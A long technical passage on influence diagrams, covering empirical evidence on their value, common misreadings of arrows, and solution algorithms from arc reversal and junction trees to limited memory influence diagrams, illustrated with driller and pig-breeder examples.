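One controlled experiment tested a related claim, that drawing an influence diagram first leads to better spreadsheets. In *The Use of Influence Diagrams in the Design of Spreadsheet Models*, O'Donnell (2001) randomly assigned 49 third-year students at an Australian university to two groups. Both groups built a spreadsheet for the same forecast income statement. The 20 students in one group drew an influence diagram of the problem first, and the other 29 did not. A research assistant who didn't know which group each spreadsheet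 came from counted five types of error, such as wrong formulas and missing variables. O'Donnell concluded that the diagrams helped students understand the problem and made them less likely to leave out important variables.

This fits the Medequip case, where much of the benefit came from listing variables before building the spreadsheet. But O'Donnell's students were preparing a statement rather than making a decision under uncertainty. The comparison was also with no diagram, so a decision tree or even a written list might have helped as much.

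Other comparisons had no such groups of users. *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, from 1987, describes two ways of building a computer adviser on root disorders in apple trees. One used decision analysis with an influence diagram, and the other used an expert system, which reasons from if-then rules. The approaches differed in the effort they took and in how they handled uncertainty, but the comparison covered only one task. In *A Comparison of Decision Trees, Influence Diagrams and Valuation Networks*, Bielza and Shenoy (1997) solved a version of the nuclear-reactor problem using each of the three kinds of graph and listed their strengths and weaknesses. Their comparison is useful to an analyst choosing a notation, but they solved the problem themselves and did not test the graphs with clients.

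*Fifty years of decision analysis in operational research* (Borgonovo, Jose and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field from structuring a problem to valuing information, with influence diagrams among its main subjects. Terho and colleagues cite it for the view that the diagrams encourage participation and help stakeholders communicate. This is plausible and matches what SRI's analysts noticed in the 1970s, but better participation and communication do not guarantee a good decision.

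Better evidence would be hard to collect. Nobody can see what would have happened if a firm had chosen differently, and most large decisions occur only once. Decision analysts also refuse to judge a decision by its result. For McNamee and Celona, a good decision follows logically from the decision maker's information, options and values. The driller example supports their view, because even with the best policy, 0.14 / 0.38, or 37 per cent, of the wells drilled will be dry. But their definition also makes it hard for an unhappy client to show that an analysis was bad. A fair test would need many similar decisions, some made with diagrams and some without.

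### Hidden asymmetry and misread arrows

One complaint from practitioners is that influence diagrams don't show asymmetry, as in the nuclear-reactor problem. If Positronics decides not to bid, for example, neither its rival's price nor its own costs matter, but a client can't see this from the diagram.

In *Structuring Conditional Relationships in Influence Diagrams* (1993), Matheson and two colleagues accepted that many analysts prefer trees for highly asymmetric problems, and they extended the diagram in response. McNamee and Celona's simpler answer is to use both, drawing the diagram first and trimming the pointless branches when they turn it into a tree. For some lawsuits and research projects, where the order of events is the main difficulty, they find it more natural to start with a tree.

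Clients also misread the arrows, most often as showing causation. McNamee and Celona report that analysts adopted Howard's wording during the 1990s, saying "A is relevant to B" instead of "A influences B". Lumina warns its users not to read every arrow as a flow of material, data or money.

An arrow between two uncertain variables does not show which comes first in time. McNamee and Celona give the example of an arrow from sales in 2005 to sales in 2003, which means only that the expert will estimate the 2003 figure as if already knowing the 2005 one. Arrows into or out of a decision do show an order in time. The two kinds of arrow look alike, and a client who reads every arrow as a step in time will misread some of them.

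Reading an arrow as a cause can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a manufacturer's diagram has an arrow from Complaints to Defects because the number of complaints helps engineers estimate how many products are faulty. A manager who reads the arrow as causal might try to reduce defects by making it harder to complain, which would not change how many products are faulty.

The analysts' reply that arrows express only relevance prevents this mistake, but it also limits the advice they can draw from the diagram. In the Medequip case, the facilitator suggested using long-term contracts with customers to raise the new device's market share. The group had estimated the value of a high share that came about in the ordinary way, perhaps because customers liked the device. Arrows that express only relevance can't show whether a share secured by contract would be worth as much, because that depends on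 cause and effect.

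## Solving a diagram without a decision tree, 1983 to the 1990s

The facilitator in the Medequip case solved the influence diagram by turning it into a decision tree, the only method analysts had until the early 1980s. A computer can do the conversion automatically, putting the variables in the order the decision maker encounters them, and then solve the tree from its tips backwards, as we did for the driller. Raiffa called this backward calculation "averaging out and folding back". It gives the right answer, but starting from a diagram doesn't make the tree any smaller.

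Olmsted's 1983 thesis at Stanford suggested working on the diagram itself. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), Shachter turned this suggestion into a full algorithm that finds the optimal policy for any well-formed diagram, meaning one that has no cycles, puts the decisions in a definite order and satisfies no-forgetting. In *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Shachter (2013) credits Olmsted with examining the idea and himself with developing the algorithm. Shenoy calls Olmsted's technique the first of its kind and credits Shachter with giving it a sound mathematical footing.

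The algorithm removes one node at a time without changing the best expected utility. At the end only the utility node is left, and it holds a single number.

### The four operations

Suppose for now that the diagram has one utility node, U.

The simplest operation is to drop a barren node, a chance or decision node with no children, which is always allowed. The probabilities of a barren chance node add up to 1 whatever its parents' values, so summing over it leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. A barren decision affects nothing that the decision maker values, so every choice is equally good.

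Arc reversal turns round an arrow between two chance nodes, from X → Y to Y → X. It is allowed if no other path of arrows leads from X to Y, since with such a path the reversed arrow would complete a cycle. X and Y also inherit each other's parents. If Z stands for all the other parents of X and Y together, the new tables are

P(Y | Z) = Σₓ P(x | parents of X) × P(Y | x, other parents of Y)

P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | parents of X) × P(Y | X, other parents of Y) / P(Y | Z)

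The first line averages over X, and the second is Bayes' rule. The new tables have the same product as the old ones, so the joint distribution doesn't change. But the inherited parents make the tables larger.

A chance node X can be removed if its only child is U. Its parents become parents of U, and the new utility is an expectation:

U′ = Σₓ P(x | parents of X) × U(x, other parents of U)

If U is X's only child, no decision maker sees X before choosing and no other variable depends on it, so only X's average effect on utility matters.

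A decision node D can be removed if its only child is U and every other parent of U is also a parent of D. For each state k of those other parents, the new utility is a maximum:

U′(k) = max over d of U(d, k)

The option d that gives the maximum is the policy for state k, and the computer records it before deleting the node. The condition ensures that the decision maker knows everything else that the utility depends on. If we removed Drill while the utility still depended on Oil, we would be assuming that the driller already knew the value of Oil.

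Shachter's algorithm tries these operations in a fixed order. It first removes any barren nodes, then removes the last decision if it can. If it can't, it takes a chance node that the decision maker doesn't see before the last decision, reverses the node's arrows into other chance nodes, and removes it.

This procedure never gets stuck. If there is no barren node and the last decision can't be removed yet, at least one such unseen chance node remains. If it has several chance nodes as children, we first reverse the arrow to a child that none of the others leads to. The reversal is allowed because a second path to that child would have to pass through another child that leads to it, and there isn't one.

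The optimum survives because each removal carries out one step of a single long formula. Let I₀ be the chance variables known at the start, I₁ those that become known between the first decision and the second, and so on up to Iₙ, which nobody sees before the last decision, Dₙ. The textbook chapter *Solution Methods for Decision Graphs* proves that the best expected utility is

Σ over I₀, max over D₁, Σ over I₁, …, max over Dₙ, Σ over Iₙ of P × U

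where P is the product of all the chance nodes' tables. The proof starts with the last decision. Whatever has happened before, the best choice there is the one with the highest expected utility given what the decision maker knows. With that choice fixed, the same reasoning applies to the decision before it. Removing a chance node carries out the innermost sum, and removing a decision node carries out the innermost maximum.

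### The drilling problem by hand

For the driller the formula is

Σ over Report, max over Drill, Σ over Oil of P(Oil) × P(Report | Oil) × U(Oil, Drill)

The only possible first step is to reverse the arrow from Oil to Report, because none of the four nodes can be removed yet. Report is not barren, because it has an arrow to Drill. Drill can't be removed while the utility depends on Oil, which the driller can't see. Oil can't be removed because it has Report as a child as well as Utility.

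| Step | Arrows left afterwards | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Oil → Report | Report → Oil, Report → Drill, Oil → Utility, Drill → Utility | P(positive) = 0.38; P(oil given positive) = 0.632; P(oil given negative) = 0.097 |
| Remove Oil | Report → Drill, Report → Utility, Drill → Utility | Drilling is worth 100.5 after a positive report and −43.9 after a negative one; leaving is worth 0 |
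| Remove Drill | Report → Utility | 100.5 after a positive report (drill); 0 after a negative one (leave) |
| Remove Report | None | 0.38 × 100.5 + 0.62 × 0 = 38.2 |

The policy, recorded at the third step, is to drill if the report is positive.

The arrow from Report to Oil in the first row is part of the calculation and lets the computer look up the probability of oil for each result. To read the arrows as causes, a reader needs the driller's original diagram.

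These are the numbers that we found with the tree, but this time the computer can apply Bayes' rule by itself.

The diagram also makes it easy to find what the driller would earn without the report. The analyst deletes the arrow from Report to Drill and solves the diagram again. Report is now barren, so it can be removed immediately. Removing Oil and then Drill gives the same 11 as before, without using Bayes' rule.

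In larger problems, arc reversal takes slightly less arithmetic than a decision tree. Shenoy counted the operations in a version of the physician's problem where the disease causes the symptom through an intermediate pathological state. Finding the best policy, which is to treat exactly when the symptom is present, took 59 additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons with a tree and 49 with arc reversal.

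All ten saved operations came from applying Bayes' rule. The tree method first computed the joint distribution of all three chance variables. Arc reversal handled two at a time, which is enough because the symptom is independent of the disease given the pathological state. The saving is modest with three chance variables, but a joint distribution doubles in size with each added yes-or-no variable, while tables for two variables stay the same size.

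The saving depends on removing the disease first. If we start with the pathological state instead, reversing its arrow to the symptom makes the disease a parent of the symptom, and the computer needs a table for all three variables. Both orders give the same answer.

### Utilities that come in pieces

With a single utility node, a long series of decisions requires a large table even if each decision is simple. Suppose a firm has a machine that is in good or bad condition, and each year the firm chooses whether to service it. The year's profit depends on the machine's condition and the choice. Over ten years, a utility node for total profit has twenty parents and a table of 2²⁰ entries, more than a million. Since total profit is the sum of the yearly profits, ten tables with four entries each would hold the same information.

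Tatman and Shachter's *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (1990) represents this in the graph with a super value node, whose parents are other utility nodes. Each year has its own utility node, and the super value node combines them. Utility that can be split up this way is called separable.

The solver can then work on one year at a time. In year ten it picks the better choice for each of the machine's two conditions, which leaves two values. It averages these over how the machine might change after year nine to get a value for each condition and choice in year nine, then adds the results to that year's profits. It repeats this back to year one, and no utility table has more than four entries. This is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman had set out in the 1950s. Tatman and Shachter added a way for an algorithm to recognise from the graph when the method applies.

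Merging the utility nodes too early loses this advantage. Shachter therefore advises delaying each addition as long as possible, ideally until one of the two tables depends only on variables that the other also depends on.

### Using a Bayesian network program

By the late 1980s, AI researchers had several good programs for Bayesian networks, which have only chance nodes. The 1988 paper *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2013) showed how to use any of these programs to solve decision problems too.

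Each decision becomes a chance node. Its probabilities can be anything between 0 and 1, because the program will always be told which option to assume. The utility node becomes a yes-or-no variable, which we can call Win, with

P(Win = yes | parents of U) = (U − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

The driller's payoffs run from −70 to 200, a range of 270. The probability of Win is therefore 1 if the driller drills and finds oil, 0 if the driller drills a dry hole, and 70 / 270 ≈ 0.259 if the driller leaves.

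We then use the program to compute ordinary probabilities. After a positive report, Win has probability 0.632 if the driller drills and 0.259 if not, so the driller should drill. After a negative report, the probabilities are 0.097 and 0.259, so the driller should leave. Multiplying a probability by 270 and subtracting 70 converts it back to money: 0.6316 × 270 − 70 = 100.5, as before. This works because the rescaling is linear, so the option with the highest probability of Win also has the highest expected utility.

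When there are several decisions, Cooper applies the same step recursively, in effect building the decision tree and solving it branch by branch. This avoids storing large tables of intermediate results, but the method must still work through the tree's many branches. The approach is still used, and Terho and colleagues report that it is the default in GeNIe, which computes the expected utility of every feasible policy.

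Cooper's reduction also made approximate answers possible. Some programs for Bayesian networks give an upper and a lower bound on a probability and narrow the gap as they run. A decision maker can stop as soon as the lower bound for one option exceeds the upper bound for every other option. Other programs estimate probabilities by random simulation. Cooper's example is a doctor choosing a treatment when a complex network of bodily processes connects the disease to the only finding the doctor has seen. An exact method might take exponentially long on that network, while simulation may soon give a good estimate for each treatment. But simulation becomes slow if the finding is very rare, because few simulated patients will have it.

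One weakness of Cooper's method is that it can need many queries. With nine reports, the driller could see 512 combinations of results, and each combination needs two queries, one for each option. Shachter and Peot's *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (2013), from 1992, describes a method that needs only one query for each decision. Suppose the driller chose by tossing a fair coin, and we learn that the result was a Win. The probability that the driller drilled is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.049) = 0.71 if the report was positive, and the probability that the driller left is 0.73 if it was negative. The more probable choice is the optimal one in each case, because the coin makes both options equally likely beforehand, so the option more probable given a Win is the one with the higher chance of producing it.

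In *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*, first published in 1998, Zhang (2013) made the queries easier. His method splits the diagram at the last decision, finds that decision's policy from the downstream part alone, and replaces that part with a utility node holding the value of the best choice. This leaves a smaller influence diagram, which the method splits in the same way. Zhang also allows several utility nodes, which the two earlier reductions did not. He showed that, with a suitable Bayesian network program, his method takes at most a constant factor longer than the best methods that work on influence diagrams directly.

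### Why the order matters

The long formula alternates between sums and maxima, and swapping a sum with a maximum generally changes the answer. We can see this in the driller's problem after summing over Oil. Each entry below is the payoff weighted by the probability of that report.

| | Drill | Leave | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive report | 38.2 | 0 | 38.2 |
| Negative report | −27.2 | 0 | 0 |
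| Total | 11 | 0 | 38.2 |

If we take the larger number in each row and then add, we get 38.2, but if we add up each column first and then take the larger total, we get 11. In the second calculation, the driller makes one choice for both reports, as if without seeing them, so the difference between the two results is the report's value of information.

The order of sums and maxima thus represents what the decision maker knows at each decision. It also restricts the order in which a solver can eliminate variables. In a Bayesian network, every step is a sum, and sums can be swapped, so a program can use whichever order takes the least computation. In an influence diagram, it must first eliminate the chance variables that are still unobserved at the last decision, then that decision, then the variables that become known just before it, and so on back to the start. The program can choose the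 order only within each group of chance variables.

### Valuation networks and junction trees

Arc reversal performs divisions that it later undoes by multiplying. For the driller, it divides 0.24 by 0.38 to get the probability of oil after a positive report, then multiplies by 0.38 at the last step. The comparison of the driller's four policies showed that neither operation is necessary.

Shenoy traced the waste to the rule that the diagram must remain a proper influence diagram after every step, with a conditional probability table at each chance node. In 1992 he proposed valuation networks, which drop this rule. A valuation is a table of numbers for some set of variables. To eliminate a variable, the solver combines the valuations that include it, then takes a sum or a maximum over it, and leaves the others unchanged. Ndilikilikesha later changed the arc-reversal method to avoid the extra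 divisions too, which made it as efficient as Shenoy's.

Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, a paper from 1994, worked out in advance which tables the solver would need. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete the information arcs, join every pair of nodes that share a child, and then remove the utility nodes and the arrowheads.
2. Go through the variables in an allowed order of elimination. For each, join all its remaining neighbours to one another, then set it aside.
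3. Collect the variables that are now all joined to one another into clusters, and connect the clusters in a tree. If two clusters share a variable, every cluster between them must contain it too.
4. Starting from the outermost clusters, eliminate the variables that the next cluster inwards doesn't contain, and pass on the resulting tables.

The result is a strong junction tree, where "strong" means that it respects the order of sums and maxima. Its nodes are clusters of variables, and unlike a decision tree, it has no branches for separate scenarios. If there are several utility nodes, the method still needs some division, but only on the small tables passed between clusters.

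The example in the 1994 paper has four decisions and twelve chance variables. If each had two values, a single table for all sixteen would have 65,536 entries. The junction tree has nine clusters of at most five variables each, and the clusters' tables would have 112 entries in total.

The clusters can also show that a decision doesn't depend on some observations. In this example the decision maker sees the variable f just before the second decision, but that decision's cluster doesn't contain f, so the best choice doesn't depend on it. The variable matters only for the third decision. By the fourth decision the decision maker knows seven earlier variables and choices, and *Solution Methods for Decision Graphs* shows that two of them are enough. But the clusters can retain an observation that the policy doesn't need, as a counterexample in the textbook shows.

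### What makes a diagram hard to solve

The amount of computation a junction tree requires depends mainly on its largest cluster, because a table's size is exponential in the number of variables it covers. Computer scientists measure this by treewidth, the number of variables in the largest cluster minus one, when the clusters are chosen to make the largest as small as possible. At a fixed treewidth, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables in the diagram. Each extra unit of treewidth doubles the largest table if the variables are yes-or-no.

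The restricted order can make the clusters much larger than the graph suggests. Suppose the driller receives nine separate reports, each depending only on whether there is oil. In a Bayesian network, the program can eliminate the reports one by one, and no table covers more than one report and Oil, so the treewidth is 1. In the influence diagram, the program must eliminate Oil first, because the driller sees the reports but not the oil before choosing. This joins Oil, Drill and all nine reports in one cluster with 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. With thirty reports, the cluster would have more than four billion entries.

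Some of this work may be unnecessary. If the nine reports are equally reliable, the driller only needs to know how many were positive, which leaves ten cases instead of 512. A solver that uses only the graph can't detect this, because the reports' reliability is given by the numbers in the tables.

Finding the best order among those allowed is also NP-hard, as Jensen and colleagues point out. This means that no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Simple rules of thumb seemed to them to work very well. Solving the diagram is itself NP-hard, as Cooper had shown for Bayesian networks in 1987, so no known method makes every diagram tractable. In 2026, Terho and colleagues still found that a modern method based on junction trees became inefficient on diagrams with large treewidth.

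The size of a table also depends on how many values each variable can take. With ten values each instead of two, the eleven variables in the driller's cluster would need a hundred billion entries. Asymmetric problems enlarge the tables further because they need artificial "no result" values. One such value adds little, but the effect grows quickly when the order of tests can vary. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) gives the example of a doctor who can run two tests in either order, only one of them, or neither. Each of the two testing decisions then has three options (either test or none), and each result node has five values (positive or negative for each test, plus "no result"). The diagram's tables must therefore allow for 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 225 combinations, although only 13 histories are possible before treatment.

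Continuous variables, such as the amount of oil, have infinitely many values. A diagram that contains them can be solved exactly if every chance variable is normally distributed and its mean is a linear function of its parents. Shachter and Kenley introduced these Gaussian influence diagrams in 1989. The diagrams store means, coefficients and variances instead of tables, and the operations become short formulas. For example, if the mean of Y rises by b for each unit of X, removing X adds b² times the variance of X to the variance of Y.

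Engineers still use these formulas, sometimes for problems with no decisions in them. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (Behera and Kenley, 2025) uses node removal and arc reversal to track moving objects by radar. In 1,000 simulated runs with simple measurement noise, its estimates matched those of the standard method to within a millionth. When the noise in successive measurements was correlated, its estimates had lower errors than the standard method's.

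According to Terho and colleagues, the Gaussian method assumes that decisions can't affect the distributions of the continuous variables. That would rule out a problem like Medequip's, where the choice of product changes future sales. Analysts usually replace each continuous variable with a few representative values instead, as Medequip's facilitator did. In a large diagram, the solver's limits may force them to use fewer values than the problem needs, which can make the recommendation worse.

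All of these methods assume no-forgetting, meaning that the decision maker remembers every earlier observation and choice, and this makes long problems even harder. Suppose a driller reads one report with two possible results and makes one yes-or-no choice each month. By the last decision of the second year, the driller will know 24 reports and 23 earlier choices. Unless the graph shows that most of these are irrelevant, the policy for that decision must cover 2⁴⁷ cases, about 140 trillion.

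## Decision makers who forget: limited memory influence diagrams, 1994 to 2001

A firm makes ten yes-or-no decisions and receives one new yes-or-no observation before each. Under the no-forgetting assumption, it knows ten observations and nine earlier choices when it makes the tenth decision, so its policy table for that decision has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rows. If the firm knew only the latest observation, the table would have two rows.

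Once the firm has fixed its first nine policies, and none of them involves chance, most of those rows can never come up. The observations then determine the choices, so only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories are possible. But a solver that works backwards from the last decision hasn't yet computed the earlier policies, so it has to fill in the whole table.

The assumption is also often false. Members of a team each see different things and can't share everything they see. A process that runs for years outlasts its records and the people who kept them. A thermostat acts on the current temperature and has no memory in which to store earlier readings.

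### Decision networks

Zhang, Qi and Poole dropped the no-forgetting assumption in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, a 1993 report that became a journal article in 1994. They called their diagrams decision networks, which is confusing because Howard and Matheson had used that name for diagrams that satisfy no-forgetting.

Their main example extends the oil wildcatter's problem. Company headquarters decides whether to test and whether to drill. If the well produces, the oil and gas departments each set a sales policy for their own product. Neither department has to go first, and neither needs to know what the other has chosen. With an ordinary influence diagram, the analyst would have to order the two decisions and assume that the second department knows everything the first one knew.

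Zhang and colleagues also changed the meaning of an information arc. In their diagrams, it means that the decision maker knows the variable and that the variable may matter to the choice. The oil department may well have read the seismic test, but once it knows how much oil the well produces, the test doesn't help it sell the oil. The analyst can therefore leave out the arc from the test, which keeps the department's table small.

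Dropping no-forgetting can make a diagram harder to solve, because the best policy for each decision may depend on the policies for the others, and the solver may have to consider them all together. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the diagrams that a solver can still handle one decision at a time. Their condition, stepwise decomposability, requires a decision whose observations separate it in the graph from all the other decisions and their observations. The solver finds the best policy for that decision, replaces its part of the diagram with a utility node, and looks for the next such decision.

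### What a LIMID is

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gave these diagrams what is now their usual name, limited memory influence diagrams, or LIMIDs. They differ from ordinary influence diagrams in two ways. First, the parents of a decision node represent exactly what the decision maker knows and takes into account at that decision, with no implied arrows. Second, the decisions need no overall order, except that a decision with a path of arrows to another must come before it.

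Drawing all the arrows that no-forgetting implies turns any ordinary influence diagram into a limited memory influence diagram (LIMID). Deleting some of those arrows then represents a decision maker who forgets.

Lauritzen and Nilsson call a set of policies, one for each decision, a strategy.

### The pig breeder

Their example is fictitious, but more realistic versions of it prompted the work. A breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig fetches 1,000 Danish kroner as a breeding animal, and a pig with a certain disease fetches 300 for slaughter. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may then give it an injection that costs 100 kroner.

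The test is positive for 80 per cent of ill pigs and 10 per cent of healthy ones. A pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.1. After that, its chance of being ill depends on its health the month before and on whether it had the injection:

| | Ill next month, no injection | Ill next month, after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy now | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ill now | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The diagram has a chain of four health nodes. Each of the first three has an arrow to that month's test, and each month's treatment decision has an arrow to the next month's health. Three utility nodes represent the cost of the injections, and a fourth represents the price of the pig.

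In the third month, a breeder with full records knows all three test results and both earlier treatments, so the policy for that month must cover 2⁵ = 32 cases. In the LIMID version, the breeder keeps no records for individual pigs and knows only the pig's age and this month's test result. Each month's policy then covers two cases, which allows four deterministic policies: always treat, never treat, treat if the test is positive, and treat if it is negative.

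### Single policy updating

Three decisions with four policies each make 64 strategies, few enough to try them all. Ten months of decisions would make more than a million. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method, single policy updating, improves one policy at a time:

1. Start with any policy for each decision. Choosing every option with equal probability is often a good start.
2. Pick one decision and keep the policies for all the others as they are. The other decisions now behave like chance nodes.
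3. For each state of what the decision maker knows at the chosen decision, work out the expected utility of each option. The best options form the new policy.
4. Do the same for the next decision, until each has had a turn.
5. Repeat the whole cycle until it no longer raises the expected utility.

Expected utility can't fall at any step, because the old policy is still an option. There are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the method must stop if it always chooses deterministic policies. It stops at a local maximum, a strategy that no change to a single policy would improve.

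Each step also takes little computation. The solver optimizes only one decision at a time and sums over the other variables, so it can eliminate variables in the most efficient order, as in a Bayesian network. In the pig LIMID, no cluster in the junction tree needs more than three variables, however many months the model covers. With full records, one cluster contains every test and treatment and grows by two variables a month.

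Lauritzen and Nilsson started from a breeder who tosses a coin each month and updated the last month first.

| Step | New policy | Expected utility (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Toss a coin every month | 644 |
| Update month 3 | Treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| Update month 2 | Treat if the test is positive | 690 |
| Update month 1 | Never treat | 727 |

A second cycle changed nothing. A comparison with the other strategies showed that 727 is the best result a breeder with limited memory can achieve.

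We can check the policy for the third month by hand. For an ill pig, the injection cuts the chance of illness at the sale from 0.9 to 0.5, which is worth 0.4 × 700 = 280. For a healthy pig, it is worth 0.1 × 700 = 70. The injection costs 100, so it pays if the probability that the pig is ill exceeds (100 − 70) / (280 − 70), or one in seven. Under the final strategy, that probability is 0.77 after a positive test and 0.09 after a negative one, so injecting pays only after a positive test. In the first month the disease is rarer, so more than half of the positive tests are false alarms, and a pig cured that early has time to fall ill again.

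### What the breeder loses by forgetting

With full records the breeder would earn 729 kroner a pig, so forgetting costs 2 kroner. Choosing the right simple strategy matters much more here than keeping records. Treating after every positive test, probably the rule most people would think of first, earns 718, and never treating earns 669.

The breeder earns the 729 by never treating in the first month, treating in the second only if the first two tests were both positive, and treating in the third if either the second or the third test was positive. Lauritzen and Nilsson print a narrower rule for the third month, which is to treat if the third test was positive or the first two both were. With their numbers that rule earns only 726, less than the forgetful breeder gets, so it looks like a slip in the wording, though the figure of 729 is correct.

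The best strategy never uses test results from before the previous month, so marking each pig that tests positive with chalk would recover the whole loss.

The loss is small because each new test is fairly accurate and the pig's health keeps changing, so old results soon become outdated. It could be much larger in other problems. A driller who forgot the seismic report before deciding would lose its full value of 27.2.

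### Observations that can safely be forgotten

Sometimes the graph alone shows that a decision maker can forget an observation without losing expected utility. An observation is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and its other observations, and requisite otherwise. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that, whatever the other policies are, some best policy for the decision ignores a nonrequisite observation, so the arrow from that observation to the decision can be removed.

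The seismic report, for example, is nonrequisite for a driller who already knows whether there is oil.

The savings are larger when a decision repeats over time. Suppose the firm that decides each year whether to service a machine can see the machine's condition before it decides. Under no-forgetting, the firm in year ten remembers ten conditions and nine choices, and its table has the same 524,288 rows as before. But this year's condition d-separates all earlier conditions and choices from this year's profit, so only this year's condition is requisite and the table shrinks to two rows.

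In the pig breeder's problem, by contrast, every observation is requisite when full records are kept, because the tests are imperfect and each old result is still some evidence about the pig's health now. The forgetful breeder's diagram therefore leaves out arrows that have some value, though this costs the breeder only 2 kroner.

We get the minimal reduction of the diagram by deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations until none are left. This can take more than one pass, because deleting one arrow can make another nonrequisite. Suppose someone sees a coin land just before the first of two decisions and remembers it at the second, and the coin has nothing to do with anything they value. If we examine the first decision first, the coin looks requisite there, because an arrow runs from it to the second decision, which affects utility. Once we examine the second decision and delete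 that arrow, the coin is nonrequisite at the first decision too.

Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that every diagram has only one minimal reduction, so we can delete the arrows in any order and get the same result. The deletions don't change the best expected utility. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used the same reduction to work out which variables an AI system has an incentive to respond to.

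### When updating finds the best strategy

Single policy updating guarantees only a local maximum, but for some diagrams the graph shows that it will find the best strategy of all.

A decision is extremal if its own choice and observations d-separate the utilities it can affect from all the other decisions and their observations. What the other decision makers do or know then doesn't affect which option is best, so the decision has a policy that is best whatever the other policies are. Fixing that policy can't rule out the best strategy.

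Once an extremal decision's policy is fixed, the decision becomes a chance node, and another decision may then become extremal. If we can repeat this until no decisions are left, the LIMID is soluble. Updating each decision's policy once, in the order the decisions become extremal, then gives the best strategy.

Every ordinary influence diagram is soluble. Under no-forgetting, the last decision maker knows all the earlier choices and observations, so the d-separation condition holds trivially. Once that decision has become a chance node, the same is true of the one before it. The method is therefore useful even for people who forget nothing. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, a paper from 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) add all the no-forgetting arrows, delete the nonrequisite ones, and then update from the last decision to the first. In their four-decision example, the largest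 cluster has four variables, compared with six in the strong junction tree.

The result also depends on the starting policy. Suppose the driller first decides whether to buy the report for 10 and then whether to drill. We start with a driller who doesn't buy the report, drills without one, and would leave the site after any report. This earns 11. We update the drilling policy first, which is the right order. But because no report ever arrives, the driller's response to a positive one doesn't affect expected utility, and the solver may leave that response unchanged. When we then update the purchase decision, buying the report looks like a waste of 10, because the driller would leave the site whatever the result. The method stops at 11, although buying the report and acting on it earns 28.2.

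If the driller starts by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy the report, a report arrives half the time. The first update then sets the right response to it, and the second changes the purchase policy to buying it. Any starting policy that gives every option some chance also works. Lauritzen and Nilsson point out that two results in the 1994 article on decision networks are inaccurate because they overlook this.

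Solubility also covers some diagrams that are not stepwise decomposable. For example, if two unrelated decisions both affect a variable that no decision maker observes or values, that variable counts as a link between them under stepwise decomposability but not under d-separation.

The forgetful breeder's diagram is not soluble. The best treatment this month depends on how likely the pig is to be ill, which depends on the earlier policies, and the breeder doesn't remember what happened under them. Lauritzen and Nilsson could confirm the answer of 727 by comparing all 64 strategies, but they also showed how to check an answer when there are too many to compare. They let the breeder know the pig's true health, test result and treatment from the previous month. This makes the diagram soluble, and its best strategy earns 732. Extra information can't lower the best possible earnings, so no forgetful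 strategy can earn more than 732, and the 727 found by updating is within 5 of the best. The bound remains easy to compute over many months, because the reduced tables have only eight rows each.

### Two people who cannot communicate

The method fails on some diagrams that are not soluble. Suppose two people must each choose a or b, and neither can see the other's choice. Together they earn 10 if both choose a, 5 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. The LIMID has two decision nodes and one utility node, and its only arrows go from each decision to the utility.

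If both people start at b and we update the first person's policy, b earns 5 and a earns 0, so the first person stays at b. The same goes for the second person. The method stops at 5, half of what the pair could earn, because it changes one policy at a time and neither person can reach the better outcome alone.

Starting from coin tosses helps here. Against a partner who chooses at random, choosing a earns 5 on average and choosing b earns 2.5, so the first person switches to a and the second follows. But this fails if the pair loses 8 when the first person chooses a and the second chooses b. Against a random partner, a now earns the first person only 1 on average, while b still earns 2.5. The first person settles on b, the second follows, and the pair is stuck at 5 again. Updating the second person first would have led to 10, but we can't tell from the graph which order to use.

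With more decisions, there can be many such local optima, which *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) attributes to imperfect recall breaking up the space of strategies. According to Terho and colleagues, Hugin still uses single policy updating by default, so it can miss the best strategy. Guaranteeing the best strategy is computationally hard in general, and exact methods came later.

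Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, treat a team whose members share the same beliefs and preferences as one rational person with imperfect recall. They call a strategy stable if changing the policy for any single decision wouldn't improve it, an idea close to equilibrium in game theory, and they extend this from single decisions to sets of decisions. Changing both people's policies together moves the pair from b to a in one step. However, the number of combinations to compare multiplies with each decision added to the set.

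### Tossing coins and agreeing in advance

A LIMID may seem to underrate forgetful decision makers, who might do better by tossing a coin or agreeing on a plan beforehand.

If each decision has its own policy, at least one of the best strategies uses no randomness. With the other policies fixed, some definite policy does at least as well as any random one, for the same reason as in the driller's case. We can therefore replace the random policies with definite ones, one at a time, without making the strategy worse.

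The argument fails if several decisions have to share one policy. Suppose two identical robots each search one of two rooms, and together they earn 10 if they choose different rooms and 0 if they choose the same one. They run the same program and neither can tell which robot it is. Any fixed rule sends both to the same room and earns 0, but if each robot tosses its own coin, they earn 5 on average. Solving a LIMID with a separate policy for each robot would give 10, because it could assign them different rooms, which their shared program can't do. So the objection is right about some very simple controllers, and an analyst who models one as an ordinary LIMID will overestimate its performance.

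The pig breeder avoids this problem by knowing the pig's age, which allows a different policy each month. A breeder who also forgot the age would have to use the same rule every month. The best such rule is to treat after every positive test, which has an expected value of 718.

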